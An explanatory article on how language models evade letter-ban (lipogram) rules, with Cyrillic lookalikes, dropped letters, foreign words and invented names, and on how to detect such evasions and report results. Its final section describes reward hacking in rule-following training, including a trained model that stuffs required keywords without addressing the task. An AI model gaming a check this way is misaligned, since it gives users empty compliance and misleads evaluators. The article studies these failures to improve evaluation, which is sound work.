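Replacing a letter keeps the length and rough shape of the word. In the instruction to fold the tie over by "four to four and a half unches (10-12 cm)", the metric figure makes the meaning clear. Without such help, a replacement can mislead more than a gap, because the result may look like another word. In the masked critique of the Mona Lisa without "a", "the míster" apparently stands for "the master".

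The ban on "i" also rules out every word ending in "-ing". The tie instructions get around this with "by fold the part", where English needs "folding". The words are spelled correctly, but the phrase is ungrammatical.

A hyphen shows the reader where a letter is missing, so "l-ft" is easier to read than "lft". Older books masked swear words the same way, as in "d--n". The masked tie instructions without "e" also have "sid-" for "side" and "n-d", apparently for "end", with the hyphen in the wrong place. The model wrote "n-d" even though it had called the end of the tie its "finish" and its "tip" earlier in the same response.

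### Accents and lookalikes

A simple search for "a" doesn't find the "á" in "Moná Licá". The name remains recognisable, but an English reader still sees the banned letter with a mark over it. The same response also puts accents where the ban required no change, as in "complexití" and "virtuosití", which normally end in "y".

Another masked critique, written under a ban on "e", includes a promise to proceed "without utilizing 'é' or any of its variants". Unlike the restatements that failed in Vasileva's benchmark, this one passes because it names "é" instead of "e", but it misstates the rule.

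Lookalike letters are harder to notice. With "a" masked, Mistral's history of artificial intelligence mentions "Marvin Minsky" and "logic-gated programs". Melcer and colleagues report that no masked response contains the banned letter and that all the non-English characters in this one are Cyrillic, so each apparent "a" must be the Cyrillic letter of the same shape. The text is as easy to read as ordinary English, but a reader wouldn't recognise it as a lipogram. They may discover the substitution only when a search for "Marvin", typed on an English keyboard, finds nothing.

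The story about the cobbler calls him a "cobblep", despite the ban on "e". The last two characters are probably the Cyrillic "ер", which look like "ep" but sound roughly like "er", so someone who knew both alphabets could read the word as "cobbler".

### Words from another language

The Russian phrase "компьютерная наука" passes for the same reason as the altered "Marvin", because none of its characters has the code of the banned letter. Unlike the altered "Marvin", it also contains nothing that looks like the banned letter, here a "u", but someone who reads only English can't understand it or sound it out. A Russian reader would have no trouble, because both words are real and correctly spelled. So is "Тюринг", the Russian form of Turing, in the next sentence. That sentence also places Turing in the "mid-20th венгарда", where the last word should mean "century" but doesn't seem to be Russian.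 Readers of either language have to guess its meaning from the context.

One word in the history written without "a" is both a lookalike and a foreign word. The response contains "Pioneers such Kak E.N. Turing" where English needs "such as", and "как" is Russian for "as". If the model wrote the Russian word, the middle letter is Cyrillic but looks just like the banned "a". An English reader sees the banned letter and doesn't understand the word either.

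A foreign word in the Latin alphabet may be easier to guess. In the masked critique without "e", "our ojo" (Spanish for "eye") is drawn to the painting. The critique also calls the sitter's face "countanza", "counténanc", "visagio" and "facia" in a row. These look vaguely Italian or French, but the first three aren't standard words in either language. A reader can work out the meaning because there are so many attempts at it.

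### Invented words and names

"Necktube" joins two English words into a plausible-looking one, so it gives no sign that anything is missing. A reader might picture a tubular scarf and be unsure how to tie it. For the same prompt, AprAD produced "neckwear", an ordinary word that also avoids "i".

AprAD had the best intent rating of the three enforced methods, but it also invents words. In its story without "e", a knight called Sir Gavr goes "past lilac valms". An invented name is probably fine for a knight in a story, but "valms" means nothing. Its instructions for tying a tie, written without "o", begin with the tie "unwinded", presumably because "unwound" contains the banned letter.

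Inventing a name does more harm when the person or thing is real. AprAD's critique of the Mona Lisa, written without the letter "a", can't use "Leonardo", "da", "Mona" or "Lisa". It attributes the painting to "Leonymus Léonifor de Vinci" and calls it the "Lizone Jocundity" or "Smiling Lioness". It later calls the painter "Leonifor", without the accent. A reader who didn't already know the painting would learn two false names for it and two for its painter. The response could have described him instead, for example as "the Florentine genius", which has no "a".

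The same critique says the painter completed the work in the "mid-1500s", though Leonardo died in 1519. The ban may have caused this error too, since "early" contains an "a".

Over a longer text, invented names also become inconsistent. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that Miss Baker in *The Great Gatsby* could become "Miss Bakar" in one place and "Miss Baking" in another, because the model rewrote each paragraph separately. They fixed this by replacing every name that contained an "e" with a chosen alternative before the model started. Their published opening still has "Buccluich" for "Buccleuch". It also misspells "Gatsby" as "Gatbsy" and "Midas" as "Midus", but those names have no "e" to avoid, so not every odd name in a lipogram is a workaround.

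### Outputs too short to test anything

ASAp's critique of the Mona Lisa without "e" is only "In this", and its story without "e" is only "I." Both outputs avoid the letter but don't complete the task. About 39% of random two-word draws from *The Great Gatsby* would also pass (0.6246²).

One of these short outputs looks more deliberate. Asked for a history of artificial intelligence without the letter "a", ASAp returned "History of Intelligence", which drops "artificial" as the ban requires and could be the title of a proper answer. But those three words don't show that the model could have written the history.

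An output can also be long and contain nothing to test. When Balasubramanian and colleagues banned all five vowels at once, their system produced a long run of brackets. They argue that such a ban leaves only numbers and punctuation. It also leaves words like "my", "dry" and "rhythm", though too few to retell *The Great Gatsby*.

### Four readings of the rule

Some outputs are workarounds on one reading of the rule and good lipograms on another. At least four readings are possible, each stricter than the one before:

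1. **Code.** The text contains no character with the banned letter's own code. A simple letter check tests only this.
2. **Visible letter.** The text also contains nothing that a reader would recognise as the letter, whatever its code or accent.
3. **Spelling.** Every word is also a properly spelled word, or an established name, in the expected language.
4. **Full form.** The letter is also absent from the full form of every abbreviation, contraction and numeral.

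Melcer and colleagues' instructions to raters fall somewhere between the visible-letter and spelling readings. Lookalikes count against a response, but the words "excessively" and "unnecessary" allow an occasional dropped letter or a justified accent. The table applies the four readings to some borderline cases under a ban on "e".

| Text | Code | Visible letter | Spelling | Full form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
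| café | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| polisht | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on the dictionary | Depends on the dictionary |
| 'twixt | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| cm | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| 12 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| jr. | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| chiaroscuro | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

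**Accents in English and French.** English allows both "café" and "cafe", so it is hard to argue that the accent turns "e" into another letter. The argument is stronger in French, where an accent can distinguish two words, as in *marche* ("walks") and *marché* ("market"). But French dictionaries file "é" under "e", and Perec avoided the accented forms in *La Disparition* too. Only the code reading permits "é" in either language. Some alphabets count an accented form as a separate letter, as Swedish does with "å", so a Swedish lipogram without "a" could reasonably use it.

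**Loanwords.** AprAD's critique without "e" uses "chiaroscuro", a word borrowed from Italian. English dictionaries list it, so even the full-form reading allows it. "Visagio" fails the spelling reading because English never borrowed it. Some dictionaries include loanwords that others omit, so a researcher who adopts the spelling reading has to choose a dictionary in advance.

**La Gioconda** is the Italian name for the Mona Lisa, and English writers on art also use it. Someone who accepts established names will allow it, but someone who wants only English words may not. It appears in the masked critique under a ban on "e", where the substitution is unnecessary because "Mona Lisa" has no "e" either. It would be useful under a ban on "m" or "s". AprAD's version, "La Joconda", seems to mix the Italian name with the French *La Joconde*. It isn't an established English name, so it fails the spelling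 reading.

**Archaic and dialect spellings.** The masked story uses the older spellings "polisht" for "polished" and "staid" for "stayed". A historical dictionary would list "polisht", though a modern one might not. A modern dictionary would list "staid", but as a different word meaning "sedate". These spellings might suit a story written in an old-fashioned style throughout, but beside "wndw" and "frm" they look more like dropped or changed letters that happen to match old usage. The story also uses "thru", a common informal spelling, although "through" has no "e" to avoid.

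**Contractions.** Human writers of lipograms use old contractions too. World Wide Words' *Lipogrammatist* quotes a nineteenth-century verse without "e" that includes the line "To quiz in vain, for 'tis most plain". The full form "it is" has no "e" either, so the poet probably chose "'tis" for the metre, and all four readings allow it. "'Twixt" is different because its full form, "betwixt", contains an "e". The masked tie instructions use "o'r". The usual poetic contraction of "over" is "o'er", which has an "e", so "o'r" is another dropped letter and fails the spelling reading.

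**Abbreviations and numerals.** AprAD's tie instructions without "e" give lengths in "cm", which most readers would accept. Wright's treatment of "Mr." would rule it out, because "centimetre" contains the letter. The same strictness would rule out "12 books", which replaces Fitzgerald's "a dozen volumes" in Balasubramanian and colleagues' lipogram, because a person reading it aloud would say "twelve". Their simpler program, which swaps in synonyms from a word list, turned "younger" into "jr." This passes Wright's test, since "junior" has no "e", but English speakers wouldn't begin a sentence about their youth with "In my jr."

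All four readings concern only letters and spelling, so a text can satisfy them all and still be inaccurate or incomplete. Mistral's masked history without "u" calls symbolic reasoning alone "insignificant" for real-world problems, where the right word was almost certainly "insufficient". AprAD's description of elephants without "u" is in good English, and it avoids "four" by describing "two long front legs and a pair of smaller hind legs". But it never mentions a trunk or tusks, because both words contain the banned letter. The masked description does include the trunk, as a "nose or proboscis".

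### Examples from prompting alone

All the samples in the first table come from enforced generation. Published examples of workarounds from prompting alone are scarce, especially from recent models.

The clearest report of this comes from Balasubramanian and colleagues, whose first prompt was "Rewrite the text without using the letter e". The models often responded by deleting the "e" from words instead of choosing other words. For the Llama models, they changed the prompt to forbid "any words containing the letter 'e'", which directs attention to word choice. They say that refining the prompts gave better results, but they don't report how often the deletions occurred before or after, and they print no samples from that stage. Their models were also small and are now old (T5-small, Llama 2 with seven billion parameters and Llama 3 with eight billion), so the report is little evidence of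 how common such deletions are now.

The story Mistral wrote without enforcement contains a borderline case. It places a potter's home "'twixt a grove" of trees, and "'twixt" avoids the "e"s in "between". But the story breaks the ban many times elsewhere, so the word may be part of its fairy-tale style.

Vasileva tested much newer models, but her results can't settle the matter. She prints none of the lipograms that passed, and a response full of misspellings like "villagrs" would pass her letter check.

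Vasileva does describe a shortcut under a different rule. The prompt asked for seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted, counted and revised its sentences, but two of the three pairs that should have matched were still off by one word. Llama 3.1 405B wrote four sentences and then repeated the first three in reverse order, which gave counts of 13, 14, 27, 57, 27, 14 and 13. Vasileva doesn't consider this a violation, because the prompt didn't require the sentences to be different. The shortcut required no misspellings or foreign words, but the reader got nearly half of the text twice.

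## How to tell compliance from a workaround

A plain search for the banned letter tests only the code reading of the rule. To apply the stricter readings, a program has to clean up the response, compare its characters and words with what the prompt called for, and pass on what remains to a judge. The order of the steps matters:

1. Isolate the answer from any commentary.
2. Fold case, so that "E" and "e" count as the same letter.
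3. Decompose accented characters and remove the accents.
4. Replace lookalike characters with the letters they resemble.
5. Identify the script and language.
6. Check the spelling.
7. Check length, grammar and meaning.

The program searches for the letter again after each of steps 2 to 4. The later steps look for workarounds that don't involve the letter. Every step can also flag text that obeys the rule, so the program should keep the original response and record which step flagged it.

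### From the response to its letters

Vasileva's program scores only the text between two answer tags. If a response has several pairs, it uses the last, because a model may revise its answer partway through. If the closing tag is missing, it scores everything after the opening one, so a response that ran out of tokens is still scored. The program also has to discard the tags, because a prompt might ban a letter in the word "answer". False alarms occur when a model leaves the tags out, because the program then scores the model's commentary too.

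Case folding is simple in English but can go wrong in other languages. Turkish treats dotted "i" and undotted "ı" as separate letters, and the capital of "ı" is "I". Standard folding turns this capital into "i", so a check for a ban on "i" would reject a Turkish sentence that begins with "Irmak" ("river") even if it contains no "i".

The next two steps rely on Unicode, the standard that gives each character its code. In Unicode, "é" can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four ways of making such text uniform. One of them, NFD, splits accented characters into base letters and marks wherever Unicode defines a decomposition, so that a search for "e" finds the one in "é". Removing the marks is a separate step that is not part of normalization. It helps the spelling check by turning "café" into "cafe".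 Removing them causes a false alarm in Swedish, where "små" ("small") becomes "sma" and fails a ban on "a" although "å" is a separate letter.

A broader form, NFKD, also converts circled, superscript and full-width letters into ordinary ones. The program should fold case again after applying NFKD, because the first folding leaves a bold mathematical "𝐄" unchanged and NFKD then turns it into an ordinary capital "E". The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKD blindly, because it can erase distinctions that matter. For example, it turns "™" into "TM", so a trademark sign would break a ban on "t".

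Neither normalization form changes the Cyrillic "а" in Mistral's "Marvin". Normalization merges different encodings of the same character, such as the two versions of "é". In Unicode, the Cyrillic and Latin letters are separate characters that look alike, and neither decomposes into the other.

Lookalikes need a separate table, which the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) provides. Its purpose is to stop fraud, such as a fake "paypal" spelled with Cyrillic letters. For text that runs from left to right, a program converts a string into what the standard calls a skeleton:

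1. It puts the string into NFD.
2. It removes characters that are normally invisible, such as zero-width joiners.
3. It replaces each remaining character with the representative of its group of lookalikes, so the Cyrillic "а" becomes the Latin "a".
4. It applies NFD again.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons match. According to *confusable detection without nfkc*, by the programming blogger paultendo, the Chromium browser compares the skeletons of web addresses with those of popular sites. A lipogram has no second string to compare, so the program has to search its skeleton for the banned letter.

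Using the table this way can cause false alarms. The table maps the digit "1" to "l", which is harmless when a program converts both strings before comparing them, but it would make "12 books" fail a ban on "l". The Unicode Consortium acknowledges that its test may be overly inclusive. A checker can avoid this problem by leaving unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation as they are and applying the table only to other characters.

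The order matters because the lookalike table and Unicode normalization sometimes disagree. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, paultendo counts about 6,565 characters in the table. NFKC makes the same replacements as NFKD and then recombines letters with their accents. paultendo notes that the table maps "ſ", the long "s" of old printed books, to "f", while NFKC maps it to "s". A program that used the table without normalizing first would turn "loſt" into "loft", a dictionary word that passes a ban on "s".

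### Script, language and spelling

A script test can catch "компьютерная наука", Mistral's Russian for "computer science", which replacing lookalikes misses because nothing in it resembles the banned "u". The Unicode Consortium's version assigns each character to one or more scripts and counts digits and most punctuation as belonging to all of them. A string is mixed if no script is common to all its characters. This test flags "Marvin" with a Cyrillic "а", but it passes "компьютерная", which is entirely Cyrillic, and "scope" written entirely in Cyrillic lookalikes. The program therefore also has to compare each word's script with the one the prompt called for, using the original characters because the previous step has already replaced some of them. Scientific terms such as "β-carotene" cause false alarms because they mix Greek and Latin letters.

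A script test can't flag "our ojo", because Spanish and English share an alphabet. Software that identifies languages could flag a whole paragraph of Spanish, but a single word gives it little evidence. It might also flag a legitimate title such as "La Gioconda". The spelling check is better suited to isolated foreign words.

A dictionary check calculates the out-of-vocabulary rate, the share of words missing from a reference dictionary. It should catch "villagrs'" and "visagio", but it misses "plant" for "planet" because "plant" is also a word. It can also flag names and regional spellings. Under a ban on "z", Balasubramanian and colleagues' system wrote "criticise", which is correct in British English but may be missing from an American dictionary.

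The table shows the procedure applied to five workarounds and one proper lipogram. All six come from Mistral and pass a plain search for the banned letter.

| Output | Banned letter | Step that catches it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Moná Licá | a | Accents | "á" becomes "a" |
| Marvin, with a Cyrillic "а" | a | Lookalikes | The Cyrillic letter becomes "a" |
| компьютерная наука | u | Script | Both words are in Cyrillic |
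| villagrs' | e | Spelling | No dictionary lists it |
| In this | e | Length | The prompt asked for a critique |
| this painting is a symphony of color and form | e | None | It obeys the rule |

The minimum length has to depend on the task, because two words may be a complete answer to a request for a title. Checks of grammar and meaning are harder to automate, and the *Great Gatsby* study shows how they can fail.

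### A perfect letter score for deleting every "e"

Balasubramanian and colleagues turned all 47,094 words of the novel into a lipogram without "e", one paragraph at a time. They compared three language models with three baselines. The first was the program that deletes every "e". The second replaced words with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning, and deleted the "e"s from any word without a suitable synonym. The third was GPT-4o with prompting alone.

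The three models were T5-small, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Balasubramanian and colleagues trained them further on pairs of sentences and paraphrases. For T5, the training also minimised

λ₁ × (penalty for "e") + λ₂ × (penalty for lost meaning)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two. They then used masking, together with a beam search over 20 partial texts. As the earlier version by Balasubramanian and colleagues explains, each output had to be between 50% and 150% as long as the original paragraph. The system produced three candidates per paragraph with T5 and Llama 2, and ten with Llama 3, and kept the one closest in meaning to the original. Finally, it cut irrelevant endings and ran the text through two programs that correct grammar and style.

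The study used five measures. The first column of the table gives the share of words that contain an "e". For similarity, a small language model turns each paragraph into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors of the original and the lipogram:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Identical paragraphs score 1. The out-of-vocabulary rate is the same measure as in the spelling check. LanguageTool, a free grammar and spelling checker, counted the mistakes per paragraph. A higher readability score means the text is harder to read.

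| Text | Words with "e" | Similarity | Out of vocabulary | Mistakes | Readability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original novel | 37.54% | 1.00 | 35.56% | 1.19 | −3.10 |
| Every "e" deleted | 0% | 0.61 | 51.32% | 29.26 | −2.21 |
| Synonyms | 0% | 0.67 | 40.21% | 24.85 | −2.78 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 5.94% | 0.74 | 40.21% | 1.62 | −2.83 |
| T5 | 0% | 0.69 | 35.27% | 10.39 | −3.15 |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 0.65 | 37.41% | 16.40 | −3.75 |
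| Llama 3 | 0% | 0.71 | 36.37% | 1.08 | −3.96 |

Deleting every "e" gives a perfect letter score, the same as Llama 3's. GPT-4o has the worst letter score of the six, although its text is mostly fluent. Its version of the opening sentence includes "time", "imparted" and "over", which all contain an "e".

Similarity scores barely distinguish the deletion program (0.61) from Llama 2 (0.65). The synonym program scores higher than Llama 2, although it begins the novel "In my jr. and mor vulnrabl days my don afford m about guidance". The measure also favours the models, because the system used similarity to choose among its candidates. Llama 3 had ten candidates and Llama 2 had three, which may account for part of the difference between their scores.

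The count of mistakes separates the texts much better, at 29.26 for deletion, 16.40 for Llama 2 and 1.08 for Llama 3. LanguageTool also checks spelling, so it probably counts words like "youngr" as mistakes, and the score is partly another spelling check. Some of Llama 2's mistakes may be trivial, since its sample sentence has stray spaces before the comma and the full stop. The models also had an advantage because the system corrected their texts with LanguageTool before LanguageTool scored them, which may explain why Llama 3's text had slightly fewer mistakes than Fitzgerald's. The unit is uncertain, though this doesn't affect the ranking. Balasubramanian and colleagues define the score as mistakes per paragraph, but their earlier version labels it as a percentage.

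The out-of-vocabulary rate needs a baseline, because the dictionary lacks 35.56% of the words in the original novel. Balasubramanian and colleagues attribute this largely to names and obsolete words, but more than a third of Fitzgerald's words can hardly be either. The dictionary may also lack inflected forms such as "turning". The novel itself would fail a fixed limit of, say, 10%, so the increase over the original is a more useful measure. That increase is 15.8 percentage points for deletion, 4.7 for synonyms and 0.8 for Llama 3. GPT-4o's rate matches the synonym program's to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

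Where there is no original text, a researcher could use the same model's answer to the same request without the ban as the baseline.

Deletion changed more than a third of the words but raised the share missing from the dictionary by less than 16 points, so many of the altered words must either have been missing before the deletion or still have matched an entry after it. T5's share is slightly lower than the novel's, even though its output begins "I now, in my young, and my most old and as my My dad". These are all dictionary words, so only a check of grammar or meaning would reject the sentence.

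### Which parts of the system mattered

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested what each part of the Llama 3 system contributed by removing parts and repeating the test on the first 200 paragraphs. The two versions of their paper agree on every measure except similarity.

| Llama 3 system | Similarity, earlier version | Similarity, published version | Out of vocabulary | Mistakes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
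| Complete | 0.69 | 0.69 | 35.04% | 0.88 |
| Without extra training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 63.17% | 26.47 |
| Without beam search and choice of candidates | 0.68 | 0.42 | 35.74% | 0.93 |
| Without final corrections | 0.70 | 0.43 | 36.53% | 2.37 |

The extra training on paraphrases mattered most in both versions. Without it, masking still guaranteed a perfect letter score, but Llama 3's out-of-vocabulary rate was higher than the deletion program's rate for the whole novel. Masking alone can therefore damage spelling more than deleting the letter does.

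The versions disagree about how much the other parts affect similarity. Removing them made almost no difference in the earlier version but lowered similarity by more than a quarter of a point in the published one. The published text still says that removing the final corrections raised similarity by 0.01, which contradicts its own table, so neither set of similarity figures is safe to rely on. The effect on mistakes is clearer. The final corrections reduced them from 2.37 to 0.88, a substantial improvement but far too small to explain the gap between Llama 3 and the deletion program.

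### How meaning fades as the letter gets more common

Balasubramanian and colleagues then banned each letter of the alphabet in turn, and several groups of letters, over the same 200 paragraphs. The loss of meaning began with letters more common than "u", the 16th rarest. They call the decline exponential in their introduction, but in their results section they describe it as linear until the banned letters make up about 40% of the characters in ordinary text. After that, similarity is no better than noise. In the earlier version of the paper, they note that it stays above zero because the system always picks the most similar of several candidates.

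Mistakes followed a similar pattern, staying below two per paragraph for letters up to "u" and then rising sharply. Banning a single vowel was no harder than banning an equally common consonant. This suggests that vowels are hard to avoid mainly because they are common, although banning several vowels together hurt performance more.

The result for "u" is doubtful. For each letter, Balasubramanian and colleagues print a version of the advice the narrator's father gives him. Their sample for "u" repeats Fitzgerald's sentence word for word, including "you" and "just". This may only be a mistake in the table. But if the system left other paragraphs unchanged too, the similarity score for "u" is too high, and "u" is the letter they use to mark where the decline begins.

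Their other samples show how a text can pass every letter and spelling check but lose its meaning. The father tells his son to remember that other people "haven't had the advantages that you've had". Without "o", this becomes "All the benefits that I've had haven't had any advantages", which is grammatical but meaningless. Without "n", the son must remember people "who have the same privileges as you", the opposite of the original. The reversal is unsurprising because "not", "no", "never" and "-n't" all contain the banned letter. A similarity score could easily miss it, since both sentences are about other people's advantages.

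In the version without "e", the narrator gives the advice to his father, because "he told me" has become "I told him". The narrator later says he "was born in 1891, just as my dad was born". A reader notices at once that something is wrong, but a spelling checker wouldn't flag either error. As Balasubramanian and colleagues acknowledge, the study's measures also treat each paragraph separately, so they can't detect a character whose pronouns change from one paragraph to the next.

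Low similarity can also be a false alarm, because a good lipogram has to change many words and is expected to score below 1. Original writing may have no source text to compare with.

### Asking people about intent

Melcer and colleagues asked people to make the judgement instead. They gave 100 responses in random order to four AI researchers who weren't otherwise involved in evaluating the method. Each rated 25 responses without being told which method had produced them. Responses that contained the banned letter were already marked, and the researchers rated each of the others 3 (follows the intent), 2 (ambiguous) or 1 (violates it).

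The scale is easy to use and covers workarounds that no dictionary or character table would catch. Its main limitation in this experiment is that only one researcher rated each response, so we can't tell from the scores whether one researcher would accept "polisht" and another wouldn't. The instructions leave room for such differences because they list "excessively" dropped letters as a fault without defining an excess. On average, each researcher saw only about six responses from each method, so one lenient rater could noticeably change a method's score.

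With two ratings per response, researchers could measure agreement beyond chance, for example with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters because two raters can often agree by chance. For masking, 60% of the ratings were 3, 12% were 2 and 28% were 1. Two raters who assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree 45% of the time (0.6² + 0.12² + 0.28²). If the actual raters agreed on 80% of responses, κ would be about 0.63.

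The raters also had help that an ordinary reader wouldn't, because their file highlighted lookalike letters such as the Cyrillic "а". This ensured that they noticed the letters, so we can't tell whether they would have spotted them unaided. They may also have been able to tell which method produced a text, since ASAp tends to produce tiny fragments that are easy to recognise.

A response can also get a 1 either for containing the banned letter or for avoiding it by a workaround. An average of 2 could mean that every response was ambiguous, or that half were good and half were workarounds. The counts for each rating, separated by reason, are more informative than the average.

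### Asking another model

Human ratings are slow, so many benchmarks use a language model as the judge. Vasileva objects that a judge struggles to detect broken rules in the same cases where models struggle to follow them. This is plausible for rules about letters, because a judge, like the model it rates, normally reads tokens rather than letters. But she didn't use model judges or measure their accuracy, so her benchmark doesn't test the claim.

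In the earlier spelling experiments, Wang and colleagues' largest token-based model was wrong about one time in nine when judging whether a real word contains a given letter, but several models that Larni and colleagues tested were close to perfect at a similar task. A program can search for a letter without error, so a model judge is useful only for what the program can't decide.

It isn't obvious which workarounds a judge would miss. A Cyrillic "а" looks the same to a person but changes the tokens the judge receives, and so do dropped letters. But models can often understand misspelled text, so a judge might read "villagrs'" as "villagers'" and not mark it down. The similarity score in the Gatsby study has a related weakness. It also comes from a language model, a small one that produces vectors instead of judgments, and the text without any "e"s scored almost the same as Llama 2's.

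Rohatgi and colleagues' comparison doesn't settle the matter, because they asked GPT-4o-mini only which text was more coherent.

Researchers can test a judge before they rely on it. They could take clean lipograms, add a known fault to half of them, such as a dropped letter or a lookalike character, and count how many faults the judge finds and how many clean texts it rejects. Repeating the test with one fault in 50 words and one in 500 would show whether the judge misses isolated faults in long texts. The judge's prompt could also include the results of the script and spelling checks, so the judge only has to decide whether a flagged word is acceptable.

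### What a report should state

A single pass rate combines outcomes that a user would treat very differently. Suppose a model receives 100 requests for a lipogram, with these results:

| Outcome | Responses |
|---|---:|
| Refusal, with the banned letter | 10 |
| Refusal, without the banned letter | 10 |
| Attempt that contains the banned letter | 25 |
| Workaround | 15 |
| Proper lipogram | 40 |

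A plain letter check would give a pass rate of 65%, because it accepts the workarounds and half of the refusals. Without the refusals, 55 of the 80 attempts pass, or 69%. But 15 of those 55 (27%) were workarounds, so only 40 of the 100 requests produced what the user asked for.

A report should therefore give separate rates for passes, workarounds and refusals, with the total behind each percentage. Evaluators need to identify refusals before counting passes, since a refusal can pass or fail by accident, and GPT-5.2's score shows how much refusals can change a ranking. Ambiguous responses should have their own row. The report should also state the banned letters, the language, the required length, the dictionary and how the rule was interpreted, because the interpretation determines whether borderline words such as "café" are allowed.

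An evaluation should score quality separately from compliance, both for the proper lipograms and for all attempts. The first score alone would overstate the quality of a model that succeeds only when the banned letter is easy to avoid. Scoring responses to the same requests without a ban would show how much the rule lowers quality.

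## Where workarounds come from and when they count as cheating

A misspelling like "villagrs'" looks the same whether the sampling software forced it, the model followed its instructions literally, or training rewarded the model for similar misspellings. Each cause needs a different fix, and not all of them count as cheating by the model.

### Leftover tokens under a mask

Most of the published samples of workarounds come from masking. Without a mask, the model that Melcer and colleagues tested broke the rule every time. The ten unmasked responses they print contain slips like "theshirt", but no Cyrillic characters or dropped letters.

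The model produced clean but unacceptable responses 7 times in 25 under masking and never in 25 without it. If the underlying rate were the same without the mask, the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 3,700. The mask is therefore the main cause, and these samples don't show that the model had a strategy for getting around the ban.

The prompt may still have contributed, because it stated the ban. A model might give "mak" a higher probability when the prompt bans "e". Researchers could measure this by applying the same mask to prompts with and without the ban.

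### An instruction taken literally

A request for a text without "e" specifies the result but not the method. That may be why the first prompt Balasubramanian and colleagues tried often led models to delete each "e". The prompt's opening word, "rewrite", may have encouraged this, since a model can copy a source text and leave letters out, whereas a request for a new story provides no text to copy.

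Their later prompt for the Llama models banned words containing "e" instead of the letter itself, and also told the model to preserve the meaning as much as possible. It labeled the answer "Paraphrased Version (without 'e')". The prompt for T5 was just "paraphrase:" followed by the paragraph, so the ban reached T5 only through its training, and the mask enforced it.

The new Llama prompt, read literally, still allows misspellings. "Mak" has no "e", so a text full of such fragments obeys both versions of the prompt.

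This is weak evidence that literal reading caused the deletions. Balasubramanian and colleagues changed several parts of the prompt at once, so we can't tell which change mattered. They also don't say, when describing the prompts, whether the mask was already on. If it was, leftover tokens could explain many of the deletions. A model might also understand the request but delete the letter because it can't find a substitute.

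### A reward for passing the check

Training can also teach a model to use workarounds. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many responses, a program scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. The simplest reward for a letter ban is 1 if a letter check finds nothing and 0 otherwise. Under a ban on "e", it works out like this:

| Output | Reward |
|---|---:|
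| A good story in properly spelled words without "e" | 1 |
| An ordinary story with every "e" deleted | 1 |
| An ordinary story with a Cyrillic lookalike for every "e" | 1 |
| "I cannot do this" | 1 |
| An empty response | 1 |
| An excellent story with one "e" | 0 |
| Gibberish with one "e" | 0 |

This reward gives the good story the same score as the other four outputs that pass, so it doesn't steer training toward the good story. It also scores the excellent story with one slip no higher than gibberish.

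According to *VerIF* (2025), reinforcement learning improves performance by making the model more likely to sample correct responses. For a letter ban, any response that passes the check counts as correct, so training can reinforce a workaround only if the model already produces it occasionally.

A workaround can then spread if it passes the check more often than choosing suitable words does. Suppose a model tries to choose suitable words in 95% of its responses, which works 20% of the time, and drops letters in the other 5%, which works 90% of the time. If each round of training made the model imitate its own passing responses, and these success rates stayed the same, the share of responses with dropped letters would rise from 5% to 19%, then 52%, then 83%. In practice, training should also make the model better at choosing words, which would slow or even prevent the shift.

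Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, found a similar problem with other rules. They took ordinary requests, added rules that a program can check, and rewarded models for following those rules. Their training method, GRPO, samples several responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise its daily profit. It also required at least 972 words, the word "interview" at least five times, four other keywords and at least six highlighted sections. The trained model's response keeps repeating the required words in bold, and the part printed in the paper never mentions the flower shop. Pyatkin and colleagues present this as an example of reward hacking, earning a reward without doing the task it was meant to encourage. They don't report how often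 it happened.

Their benchmark scores suggest a wider drawback. Their own test, IFBench, has 58 rules that the models hadn't seen in training. AlpacaEval 2 measures how well a model answers ordinary requests. The table's three rows are for versions of Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
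| Reward for following rules | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Reward for rules and general quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate responses against the prompts with the rules removed, and it rated those from before the training higher. This is weaker evidence of reward hacking, because even a good lipogram might lose such a comparison when the judge's prompt leaves out the rule that made the writer avoid "the".

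The last row of the table shows their remedy. A second model scores the general quality of each response that earns a positive reward from the rule check. If V is the reward from the rule check and S is the quality score, the final reward is

- V + 1 if V is positive and S is above 7
- V − 0.5 if V is positive and S is 7 or below
- V if V is zero or negative

This restored most of the AlpacaEval score but lost about three quarters of the gain on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues call the loss in instruction following slight, which fits the IFEval score better than the IFBench score. The combined scores come from step 1,100, while their training runs typically lasted 2,000 steps, so shorter training may explain part of the difference.

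For a letter ban, this remedy would only partly remove the incentive. If V is 1 for a clean text, a badly misspelled story earns 0.5, and an excellent story with one "e" still earns 0. A story with Cyrillic lookalikes could earn the full 2 if the quality model scores it as ordinary English. Adding a spelling or script test to V would address the problem more directly.

Pyatkin and colleagues came close to testing lipograms. One of their training rules requires a given letter to appear a set number of times, which would be a letter ban if the number were zero. IFBench also includes an instruction to write a paragraph "using words that contain only one type of vowel", the rule Bök followed in each chapter of *Eunoia*. Tülu's score on the group of word rules that includes this instruction rose from 7.0 to 48.1, but they don't report a separate result for the instruction. Their experiments show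 that rewarding a check can produce empty compliance, but neither these nor the Mistral and *Gatsby* experiments show this for a letter ban.

### Shortcuts in Vasileva's passing responses

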